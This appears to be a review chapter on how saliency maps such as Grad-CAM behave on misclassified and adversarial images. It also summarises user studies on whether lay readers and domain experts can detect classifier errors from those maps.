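An adversarial image contains small changes designed to make the classifier fail, so its true class and the cause of the error are both known. Selvaraju and colleagues altered their photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.4 to about 10^−20. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the two animals, while those for "airliner" and the runner-up, "space shuttle", mostly covered the background.

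The researchers take this as evidence that Grad-CAM is fairly robust to adversarial noise. That is true of the maps for the original classes, but a user who saw "airliner" would have no reason to request them. Although the default map looked odd, the position of its highlighted area doesn't reveal the cause. A network that has learned to associate airliners with empty skies could also produce a map that highlights the background.

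The pattern also depends on the attack. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, compared two attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. One attack changes a few pixels strongly, and the other, projected gradient descent, changes all pixels slightly. Under the few-pixel attack, the Grad-CAM map for the wrong class moved towards or away from the altered pixels, while the map for the true class changed little. Under projected gradient descent, the map for the true class was badly distorted, and the map for the wrong class lay near the region the true class had occupied in the original image. The default map would then highlight the right object even though the predicted class was wrong.

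Kotyan and Vargas show only a few images and give no measurements. They computed their other set of maps with guided backpropagation, which is poorly suited to comparing classes. Still, their Grad-CAM examples and the airliner are enough to show that adversarial images don't all share one visual signature.

### Localisation when errors are included

Nourelahi and colleagues measured localisation on two sets of 2,000 ImageNet photographs, their set of correctly classified images and a random set. The table gives percentages averaged over ten networks. The box test again requires an IoU above 0.5 with the human-drawn box.

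| Method | Pointing game, correct | Pointing game, random | Box test, correct | Box test, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 85.3 | 78.0 | 62.3 | 51.6 |
| RISE | 91.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 | 42.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 82.2 | 77.1 | 45.0 | 38.3 |
| Input gradient | 78.4 | 74.0 | 47.0 | 40.4 |
| LIME | 78.0 | 67.1 | 45.5 | 35.1 |

Every method did worse on the random images than on the correctly classified ones, but this is only indirect evidence about wrong predictions. The two sets contain different photographs, and the correctly classified ones are probably easier. The random set also mixes right and wrong predictions, which dilutes any effect of the errors. For the ordinary ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's pointing game score was 91.95% on the correct set and 86.15% on the random set. If the network classified 76% of the random images correctly, in line with its overall accuracy, and Grad-CAM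 scored as well on those as on the correct set, its score on the misclassified images would be about 68%. That score would be higher if the correctly classified images in the random set were harder than those in the correct set.

The paper doesn't specify which class the maps explain when the prediction is wrong, but the Insertion scores suggest that it was the true class. The adversarially trained AlexNet classifies 40% of ImageNet correctly, and its Grad-CAM maps had an Insertion score of 0.307 on the correct set. If 40% of the random set scored that well on average and the errors scored zero, the random set would score 0.122. Its actual score was 0.112, so the errors must have added almost nothing. We would expect this if the test tracked the probability of the true class, which the network considered unlikely when it was wrong. If so, the drop in localisation was measured on maps that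 only someone who knows the true class can draw.

### How the choice of label changes an evaluation

Many published scores also don't measure what the default map shows when the prediction is wrong. The standard pointing game gives each method the true label, so it tests whether the map can find an object whose class is already given. ImageNet's localisation challenge uses the predicted class instead, but counts every misclassified image as a failure, wherever the box falls. Grad-CAM's localisation error with VGG-16 was 56.51%, of which 30.38 percentage points were the network's classification errors.

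Testing saliency maps only on correct predictions can raise or lower their scores. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested Grad-CAM on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. With a DenseNet-121, the map's highest point fell inside the diseased area for 54% of all annotated findings and 69% of those the network detected. With a vision transformer, the corresponding figures were 37% and 15%.

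Selvaraju and colleagues also tried a version of the pointing game that includes wrong predictions. They made maps for a network's top five classes and let the method reject a class if its map's highest value was below a threshold. Rejecting a class that was absent from the picture counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and an older contrastive method scored 60.30%. These scores combine finding present objects with rejecting absent ones, so they don't show how often Grad-CAM rejected a wrong prediction. Readers couldn't apply the threshold to ordinary coloured maps, because rescaling gives each map the same maximum.

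Another approach is to test whether the default map is faithful to the error. *PhaseWin* (2026) evaluates a method that searches for the image regions that contribute most to a class score. Its tests include misclassified ImageNet photographs, with the wrong prediction as the target class, so a high Insertion score means that the marked regions are enough to reproduce the mistake. On CLIP RN101, a convolutional model trained to match images with text, the new method scored 0.426, the plain gradient 0.189, and a greedy search, which picks the best region one step at a time, 0.483. Such a test is useful to developers diagnosing known errors, but it doesn't show whether anyone could recognise an error from the map.

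### False positives on chest X-rays

If a model reports a disease that isn't there, the X-ray has no diseased area to compare with the map, so localisation scores leave these errors out. Lee, Fox and colleagues (2024) show maps for some of them in *Development and validation of a deep learning model*. In a project at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, they trained networks to find signs of tuberculosis in X-rays of immigrants and refugees. The maps come from a companion network that looks for abnormalities of any kind. The paper shows ten X-rays that this network called abnormal, five correctly and five wrongly. Each has a Grad-CAM map and a map from XRAI, a method that scores whole regions.

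The two methods generally marked similar regions, though they sometimes differed in extent and strength. Their agreement may show that both reflect the same evidence in the network, but it can't show that the evidence is a sign of disease. The XRAI overlays include every region above the 70th percentile of the map's own values, so they mark something on every X-ray, healthy or not. Lee and colleagues had no outlines of the abnormalities and call this part of their work exploratory.

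### Can software detect errors from the maps?

Chapagai and colleagues tested on a large scale whether saliency maps can be used to tell wrong findings from correct ones. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both networks on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. A network flagged a finding when its score exceeded a threshold chosen on the NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and site.

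They gave each map an enrichment score: the share of the map's total value that lies inside the chest region, divided by the share of the image that the region covers. If 80% of a map's total value lies in a region that covers half the image, its enrichment is 1.6. A uniform map scores 1. They measured confidence by the margin by which a finding's score exceeded the threshold.

The table shows how well each measure separated the DenseNet's correct flags from its wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers had fitted a detector at the NIH that used the margin and whether the network gave similar probabilities for the X-ray and its mirror image. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to that detector.

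| Site | Wrong flags | AUROC, enrichment | AUROC, margin | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 64% | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 57% | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

For the vision transformer, adding enrichment changed the AUROC by less than 0.005 at every site. Across both networks and all sites, the confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011. Confidence was a better guide than enrichment, though still a modest one. In Hanoi, 57% of the DenseNet's flags were wrong. Keeping the half with the largest margins reduced that share to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50%.

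Enrichment made the detector worse in Hanoi because its relation to correctness had reversed. At the NIH, predictions whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat high enrichment as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such predictions were more often right. Much of this difference probably came from the mix of findings, since within individual findings enrichment distinguished right from wrong predictions at close to chance level at both sites. Refitting the detector with labelled cases from Hanoi corrected the direction but brought no clear gain for flagged findings. For diseases that the networks had missed, refitting improved the detector at the outside hospitals by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and site.

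Chapagai and colleagues explain the poor result for flags by noting that a confident false positive needs strong evidence, which lies in the chest just as it does for a real disease. But their score is coarse, because a map that marks the wrong lung can have the same enrichment as one that marks the right spot. They did not test other signals, such as disagreement between explanation methods, or methods designed for transformers.

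Checking a model's confidence won't reveal errors it makes with high confidence. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, supplement confidence with a measure of how typical an image's internal features are of the predicted class, and find that this helps most where confidence is unreliable. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, instead rank concepts that people can name by how strongly an image activates them. They report that this lowered the false positive rate of error detection by 3.7% on ImageNet and 9% on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. Both methods use the network's response to the image, rather than a saliency map, to look for errors.

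## Can lay readers tell from a map whether the model is right?

Lay readers mostly can't tell from a saliency map whether a prediction is right. In experiments from the early 2020s, people shown maps accepted a large share of wrong predictions, and the maps barely helped them tell these from correct ones. Maps did help with some other tasks, such as learning that a classifier relies on the background.

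When Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, workers only had to name the class that a picture depicted. Judging whether the model is right is harder, because a faithful map of a wrong prediction shows real evidence for the wrong class.

### One map for one prediction

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 experiments, each with 50 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. On average, the workers rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. They judged predictions for ImageNet photographs and for the bird photographs in CUB-200. The researchers hid the class names because a worker who read "flamingo" could have checked the prediction against the photograph and ignored the map.

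In the agreement task, workers saw a photograph with the map for the predicted class and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72.4% of the correct bird predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, they accepted 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones. Someone who couldn't tell correct predictions from wrong ones would accept both equally often, so the gap of 5.2 percentage points for birds and 15.6 for ImageNet measures how well workers could distinguish them with the map. If half of the predictions were correct, workers would judge 52.6% of the bird predictions and 57.8% of the ImageNet predictions correctly, compared with 50% by random guessing.

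BagNet's heatmaps did no better overall. The network adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so its heatmaps show exactly what it adds up. Workers accepted 75.6% of BagNet's correct bird predictions and 57.6% of its wrong ones, a gap of 18 points. On ImageNet, the gap was only 1.6 points (66.0% against 64.4%).

Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. A Grad-CAM map that covers the bird seems to support a prediction of any species, and maps for rival species often mark the same parts. However, the experiment had no group without maps, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. The workers may have leaned towards "correct" because they expect classifiers to be right. The acceptance rates therefore show that workers missed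 most errors even with the maps, but not that the maps made them more trusting.

Researchers still use this kind of test. In *EPIC* (2025), which explains predictions with typical image patches instead of saliency maps, participants agreed with 63.7% of the correct predictions on ImageNet and 61.1% on the bird photographs.

### Four maps side by side

Kim and colleagues designed a second task to reduce confirmation bias. Workers saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and had to choose the correct class. They also had to say which of the four classes they thought the model had predicted. Guessing would score 25% on either question. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

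| Question | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: which class is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Birds: which class did the model predict? | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet: which class is correct? | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet: which class did the model predict? | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the model is right, the correct class is also the predicted class, so workers could have reached 71.2% by recognising the map of the predicted class, without knowing whether the prediction was correct. The two classes differ only when the model is wrong. In those cases, workers looking at birds identified the predicted class 53.6% of the time but the correct class only 26.4% of the time, which is close to guessing. The maps evidently gave them some information about what the model had predicted and almost none about whether it was right.

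Workers' scores also varied widely around these averages. For correct bird predictions, the standard deviation was 33 percentage points, so some workers must have got nearly every answer right while others did little better than guessing.

An ImageNet photograph may contain several objects, which makes "the correct class" ambiguous. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment and showed workers the photograph's true label, but still left the four maps unnamed. Accuracy fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.2% when the model was right and from 30.0% to 27.2% when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that the label may have led workers to favour maps that outlined the named object neatly. With 50 workers per experiment, differences this small may also be due to chance.

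Workers wanted explanations even though they had trouble using them. The researchers asked them how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with explanations. On average, workers wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more for high-risk uses, such as autonomous driving. They rated their own understanding at 3.8 on average after the task, on a scale where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good", and at 3.5 after seeing their scores.

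### When the reader knows the label and the confidence

Hiding the class names isolates the effect of the map, but users of a classifier normally see the predicted class. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay participants a photograph, the class that a ResNet-34 had predicted, and the model's confidence, along with a short definition of the class and three sample photographs of it. Participants then decided whether the prediction was correct. Half judged ImageNet photographs, and the others judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet with 120 breeds.

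One group saw nothing else. The others also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, a masking method that searches for the small part of the image that best preserves the class's score
- a heatmap from a separate program that finds the most eye-catching object and takes no account of the classifier
- the three training photographs of the predicted class that were most similar to the image.

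The table shows how often participants accepted predictions for ordinary photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. The rates for wrong predictions follow from the accuracies that Nguyen and colleagues report.

| Shown besides label and confidence | ImageNet, right | ImageNet, wrong | Dogs, right | Dogs, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
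| Extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Object heatmap | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |

On ImageNet, these participants told right predictions from wrong ones far better than the workers in *HIVE*, but they did almost as well without a map. They knew what most of the objects look like, so they could compare the photograph with the label. Few people can do that with 120 breeds of dog. On the dog photographs, every group except the one with the object heatmap accepted well over half of the wrong predictions.

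Unlike *HIVE*, this experiment includes a group without maps. Grad-CAM raised acceptance of both correct and wrong predictions by 1 to 4 percentage points, so the gap between the two rates changed little, from 46.4 to 48.5 points on ImageNet and from 16.9 to 17.3 on dogs. Extremal perturbation raised acceptance of wrong predictions on dogs by 9 points and narrowed the gap to 11.5. These figures are consistent with maps making people more trusting, though the effect was small for Grad-CAM.

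### Are people with maps better than the model alone?

Nguyen and colleagues also compared their participants with a simple automatic rule, which accepts a prediction if the model's confidence is at least 0.55 for ImageNet or 0.50 for dogs, and rejects it otherwise. To estimate how each group would perform in ordinary use, they weighted the results by how often each kind of image occurs in the original datasets.

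On ImageNet, the rule made the right decision for 80.8% of the images, people who saw only the label and the confidence for 84.8%, and people with heatmaps for up to 88.8%. This is the best result for saliency maps in the experiment, but it doesn't show that the maps helped people find errors. People with maps gained mainly by accepting more predictions from a model that is usually right. In practice, most predictions are correct and confident. For correct predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8, the acceptance rate was 92.2% without a map and 98.0% with Grad-CAM. For wrong predictions with a confidence below 0.3, people in both groups rejected about the same share (78.6% and 77.6%). The group with the object heatmap also beat the rule by at least about six points, although that heatmap contained no information about the classifier.

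For dogs, the rule was right 81.1% of the time, and the group without a map and all three heatmap groups did worse. Participants with extremal perturbation did significantly worse than those without a map (56.7% against 61.7% when the test included adversarial images), but those with Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from those without a map. Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that maps hurt performance on dogs is therefore true of Grad-CAM only in comparison with the model working alone.

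A map would be most valuable when the model is confident but wrong, because its confidence misleads the reader. Without a map, people rejected 43.2% of wrong predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8 on ImageNet and 25.9% on dogs. With Grad-CAM maps, the rates were 40.2% and 19.6%. Each figure is based on only about 100 answers, so the maps may not have made people worse at rejecting these errors, but there is no sign that they helped.

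Knowing machine learning didn't obviously help either. Eleven doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in the field took the same ImageNet test. The five who used Grad-CAM judged 68.0% of the predictions correctly, compared with 72.6% for lay participants who used it. The six who saw similar training photographs scored 76.7%, almost the same as the 76.1% for lay participants who saw them. Five or six people are too few to establish a difference between experts and lay participants.

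### Guessing what the model mistook the picture for

A map might still help people understand a mistake they already know the model made. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed crowd workers ImageNet photographs that a model had misclassified, along with the correct labels, and asked them to pick the model's wrong label from five options. Some workers also saw five maps together: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image, and three from extremal perturbation, which left 20%, 40% or 50% of the image visible.

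In the first experiment, workers picked the right option 81% of the time without maps and 73% with them. But the two conditions used different photographs, 100 each, and the set without maps contained more mistakes between look-alike classes, which were easy to guess. If both sets had contained the same mix of mistakes, accuracy without maps would have been about 79%, so part of the difference came from the photographs. Most workers also took part in both conditions.

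Shen and Huang then repeated the experiment with the same 200 photographs in both conditions and separate groups of workers. Accuracy was 73% without maps and 63% with them. The researchers had sorted the mistakes by probable cause:

| Probable cause of the mistake | Photographs | Accuracy without maps | Accuracy with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model considered only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
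| Model named another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| Model confused look-alike classes | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| Model relied on the background | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| Dataset label is probably wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

Only the losses for look-alike classes and background cues were significant. Because look-alikes made up more than half the photographs, they accounted for nearly all of the overall loss.

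The choice of options probably explains why workers did so well without maps. Apart from the model's answer, the options were random labels from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the model mistook a husky for a malamute, the alternatives might have been a teapot, a bus, a lighthouse and a violin. Anyone who knows that a malamute is a dog would pick it, so a map could add little. The maps may even have distracted workers from the easy answer by drawing their attention to parts of the picture.

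The random options alone can't explain the drop in performance, since both groups had them. Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may be inaccurate precisely when the classifier fails, or that people may find heatmaps hard to interpret. They also acknowledge that showing several kinds of map together could have made each less effective. The experiment shows that this set of five maps hurt performance, but a single Grad-CAM map might have done less harm or even helped.

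### Learning to predict the model

In another kind of experiment, people study maps for several examples and then predict what the model will do with new images. They don't see maps of the new images, so a better score means they have learned something general about the model.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG-16 would recognise the cat or the horse in a photograph. For each of 14 photographs, participants studied 12 similar examples: six in which the network had correctly detected the animal, three in which it had missed one, and three in which it had detected one that wasn't there. The half who saw LRP maps for these examples predicted the outcome correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without maps. The difference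 was just significant (p = 0.045), but it amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. Showing the class scores for the examples made no significant difference.

Participants overestimated the network, expecting it to be right 67% of the time when it was right on only six of the 14 photographs. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of its successes, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to compare these outcomes. They add that a map of a miss usually highlights very little, so it can't show which missing feature would have led the network to recognise the animal.

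The maps also changed what people paid attention to. Participants listed the features they thought mattered to the network. Among those who saw maps, 83.9% of the listed features were things a map can mark, such as ears, legs or a saddle, compared with 54.6% among those who didn't. Maps may lead people to overlook properties such as brightness or contrast, which a map can't locate but which may matter as much to the network.

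*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used a similar design with 1,150 crowd workers and three tasks. Each task had three sessions, in which workers studied images with the classifier's predictions and maps, then predicted which of two classes it would choose for new images. In the first task, the classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment. In the second, it sorted leaves, which is difficult for people without training. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the model had misclassified. A control group saw heatmaps of whatever was visually striking in the image, computed without the classifier.

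The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three sessions:

| Map shown during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet, half misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control heatmap | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Input gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
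| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |

All six methods helped with huskies and leaves, while the control heatmap did not, so the benefit must have come from information about the classifier. On ImageNet, no method gave a noticeable gain. Grad-CAM was the best method for the huskies and the worst for the ImageNet photographs, so a method's result on one task does not predict its usefulness on another.

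### Judging a whole classifier

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The maps came from the input gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. Some models worked normally, while others had faults the researchers had introduced on purpose.

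The normal model received median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 for the three methods. Participants clearly rejected a model trained on partly mislabelled data, with medians of 1, 2 and 1. They also rejected a model whose last layer the researchers had reset to random weights, and one tested on unfamiliar breeds. But when asked why, participants mostly pointed to the wrong predictions and rarely to the maps. They would probably have rejected these models without any maps, though the experiment had no group to confirm this.

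One fault was harder to notice from the labels. The researchers had trained a model on photographs in which the background indicated the class, so the model could name the right class by relying on the background. Most participants remarked that the maps did not highlight the part they expected, but they weren't sure what to conclude from this. The median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, with a wide spread, and some participants still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues add that people may have relied on the labels because they could judge dog breeds, and that they might behave differently with an unfamiliar subject.

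In the more recent *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) recruited 168 graduates in information and communication technology, about half of whom had no experience with saliency maps. Each participant saw maps from only one of three methods (Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME). For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of that class's images a ResNet-50 would classify correctly. They then predicted which of six further photographs it would get right.

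Estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM. The error was 2.2 points larger with guided backpropagation and 3.2 points larger with LIME, and both differences were significant. For the individual photographs, participants were wrong 37% of the time with Grad-CAM, about 39% with guided backpropagation and about 40% with LIME. Only the difference between Grad-CAM and LIME was significant.

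Grad-CAM was thus slightly more useful than the other methods, but no group worked without maps, so we can't tell whether any of the methods helped. An error rate of 37% is better than guessing at random, but it may be no better than always trusting the model. ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet correctly, so if the test photographs were typical, someone who answered "right" every time would have been wrong only about 24% of the time.

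### Why maps help with some tasks

A saliency map gives a location, so it is most useful when readers can answer the question from the location. In the husky task, workers only had to notice that the highlights lay on the snow or the grass, and could then apply this rule to every new image. With leaves, workers had to learn which part of the leaf the classifier relied on, and the same part presumably mattered in most images.

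Readers can rarely tell from the highlighted location whether a prediction is right, because a map may mark a bird's head both when the model identifies the bird correctly and when it doesn't. In Colin and colleagues' ImageNet task, the classifier had mislabeled half of the images, so workers also had to learn when its rule fails. The researchers found that maps were more likely to fail to help people when they were visually complex or when people had trouble identifying the highlighted feature.

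It also matters whether people see one map or many. If one map of a husky highlights the snow, the classifier may rely on snow, or the image may be unusual. If several maps all highlight snow, the classifier is far more likely to be relying on it. The workers in *HIVE* and the participants in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment had to judge each prediction separately, so they had little chance to notice such a pattern.

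In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, the maps located the fault but participants still hesitated to reject the model, which doesn't fit this explanation neatly. The choice of methods may be one reason. In the husky task, the input gradient raised accuracy by only 4 points, while Grad-CAM, which Adebayo and colleagues did not include in their human study, raised it by 21. Another possible reason is that participants had to decide whether the model was fit for sale. Someone may notice that a classifier relies on the background without considering this a reason to reject it.

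The other exception is that maps hurt performance on background errors in Shen and Huang's experiment. In one example, the classifier labelled a photograph of a bathroom "shower curtain", although the picture contains no curtain. A map shows which part of the scene led to the mistake, but the worker still has to figure out which absent object usually appears in such a scene, which people can do from the photograph alone.

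### Do automatic scores predict usefulness?

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers usually compare methods with automatic scores such as the pointing game or Deletion. In most of the experiments with people, these scores poorly predicted how well people performed. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a Grad-CAM map localised the object and how confident workers were in the prediction. In the task with four maps, they also found no meaningful relationship between localisation and workers' choices.

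Nguyen and colleagues correlated three localisation scores with participants' accuracy on correctly classified photographs. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbation on both datasets. People often recognised the object without help, so they could judge the prediction correctly even when the map missed the object entirely.

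In Colin and colleagues' tasks, none of the faithfulness scores predicted whether a method would be useful. People still need faithful maps to learn how a model works, but a map can reflect the model accurately and be too complicated for anyone to understand. A simpler map can mislead people if it leaves out much of what the model used.

Kares and colleagues tested seven automatic scores. Guided backpropagation had the best value on four of them, including Deletion and the share of the map inside the object's box, although people made better estimates with Grad-CAM. Results within each method were mixed. With Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, people's estimates were more accurate for classes whose maps lay more within the box, but with LIME, they were less accurate for classes with better Insertion scores. The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not for some classes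 being harder to judge than others. With only 12 classes, a few easy or hard ones could have produced some of these relationships.

People's ratings were also a poor guide to their performance, as Samuel and colleagues' experiments had already suggested. Kares and colleagues found no significant differences in trust or satisfaction between the three methods. Researchers still rely on ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether maps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. High ratings on these questions would be worrying rather than welcome when the prediction was wrong.

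Part of the difficulty is that a single score can't cover every question a user might have. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that users rarely want to know only why the model chose a class, and that current benchmarks don't check whether a map answers the user's question. For example, a user may want to know why the model chose one species over another, but the pointing game doesn't test whether a map explains that.

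## How much does domain knowledge change the reading?

In experiments with birds, butterflies and handwritten digits, people who knew the subject noticed more of a model's mistakes, and trusted a model less when its map highlighted the wrong part. But they also trusted models whose maps looked right, even when they saw a score showing that the maps barely reflected the model. Much of this evidence is indirect, because few of the experiments used real saliency maps.

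### Where, not what

A saliency map shows where the evidence for a class is, but not what the evidence is. If a map highlights a bird's beak, the network may have responded to the beak's colour, length or curve. Grad-CAM loses this information when it adds up the channels. Suppose one channel responds to yellow beaks and another to curved ones, and both have a value of 4 in the cell that covers the beak. A class with weights of 2 for the yellow channel and 0 for the curved one gets a value of 8 in that cell, and so does a class with the weights reversed. The cell looks the same in both maps, although one class depends on the beak's colour and the other on its shape.

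Someone who knows birds can partly infer which property of a highlighted region matters. If the two most likely species differ only in beak colour, a highlighted beak makes sense, and colour is probably the reason. A lay reader doesn't know whether the beak is a good place to look, let alone which of its properties matters. This may be why the workers in *HIVE* could barely tell right bird predictions from wrong ones. However, the expert's conclusion comes from knowing how the species differ, not from the map, and the network may be using something no birdwatcher would, such as the blur around the beak.

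*Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Some knew nothing about birds, and others had watched them for years or worked with them. The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they designed mock-up heatmaps for three real identifications, two of which were wrong. Ten users found the heatmaps too coarse or uninformative, and "It's just highlighting the bird" was a common remark. "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" one experienced birder asked about the highlighted regions.

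Another experienced birder used a heatmap to explain why Merlin had misidentified a marsh wren as a house wren. The heatmap did not highlight the areas that distinguish wrens, such as the white eyebrow that a marsh wren has and a house wren lacks. Only someone who knows about the eyebrow can notice that it is not highlighted. The heatmap was a mock-up, so the interview shows how an expert reasons from a map but not whether that reasoning finds the real cause of a mistake.

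### Comparing the map with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people read a saliency map by comparing it with the map they would have drawn themselves. Readers first assume that the model classifies images as they would. They then compare the displayed map with their own map for each possible class, and a close match makes them more confident that the model chose that class. The theory puts this as

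belief after seeing the map ∝ belief before × e^(−λ(1 − s))

where s is the similarity between the displayed map and the reader's own map for the class. It is 1 if the two maps have the same proportions everywhere and 0 if they don't overlap. The number λ sets how much a mismatch counts.

For example, suppose a map gives a bird's beak 0.8, its body 0.6 and its tail 0. The reader has to guess whether the model chose species A or species B, considers both equally likely at first, and has a λ of 3.

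| Reader | Own map for A | Own map for B | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, species differ in beak and tail | Beak | Tail | 0.80 | 0 | 92% |
| Lay reader | Whole bird | Whole bird | 0.81 | 0.81 | 50% |
| Expert, species differ in beak colour | Beak | Beak | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% |

The lay reader would draw the same map for both species, so they can't use the displayed map to tell which species it belongs to. The same is true of the expert if the species differ in a property of the same part. If the theory is right, domain knowledge helps people tell which class a map belongs to only when the classes' distinguishing features are in different places.

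Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs of everyday things. A ResNet-50 had misclassified 59 of them. Participants guessed which of two labels the network had given each photograph. One was the true label, and the other was the network's wrong answer or, if the network was right, a class it often confused with the true one. A control group of 41 people saw no maps, and 46 others saw a map for each photograph. Two further groups drew the regions they considered important, one for the true labels and the other for the alternatives.

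The control group chose the true label 73% of the time, although the network had predicted it for only a third of the photographs. This fits the assumption that people expect the model to agree with them. Maps raised the share of correct guesses about the network's answer by 14 percentage points when the network was wrong, but lowered it by about 3 points when the network was right, presumably because some maps highlighted unexpected parts. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people guessed worse with the map than without it.

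The theory's predictions for individual photographs had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's guesses. Part of this correlation comes from the control group's answers, which the theory uses as the "belief before". The comparison of maps also contributes, because the predictions became significantly worse when Yang and colleagues removed it and used the control group's answers alone. But everyone in the experiment knew what a toaster looks like, so the study didn't test readers who lack the knowledge to draw a map of their own.

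*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the wrong bird predictions that participants most often failed to reject. With a ResNet-50, these include a Forster's tern misclassified as a common tern and an American crow misclassified as a common raven. The species in each pair look so alike that most people would draw much the same map for both, which suggests why domain knowledge matters. Participants saw several kinds of explanation, so the list shows which errors are hard to catch, but not how much a saliency map helps.

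### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

Expertise is hard to study because experts differ from other people in many ways besides what they know. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) avoided this problem by showing the same people a familiar and an unfamiliar subject. The 96 participants, all native English speakers, judged how a convolutional network had classified handwritten digits, both the ordinary 0 to 9 and the numerals of Kannada, a language of southern India. For each script, they saw 12 correct classifications and 9 errors. They first saw a typical example of each numeral, so they could compare shapes even in the unfamiliar script.

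With each classification came three training images that the network treated as similar. These are explanations by example, not saliency maps.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications identified as correct | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors identified as errors | 77% | 43% |
| Mean rating of errors, from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Mean time spent on an error | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |
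| Mean helpfulness of the examples for errors, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.71 |

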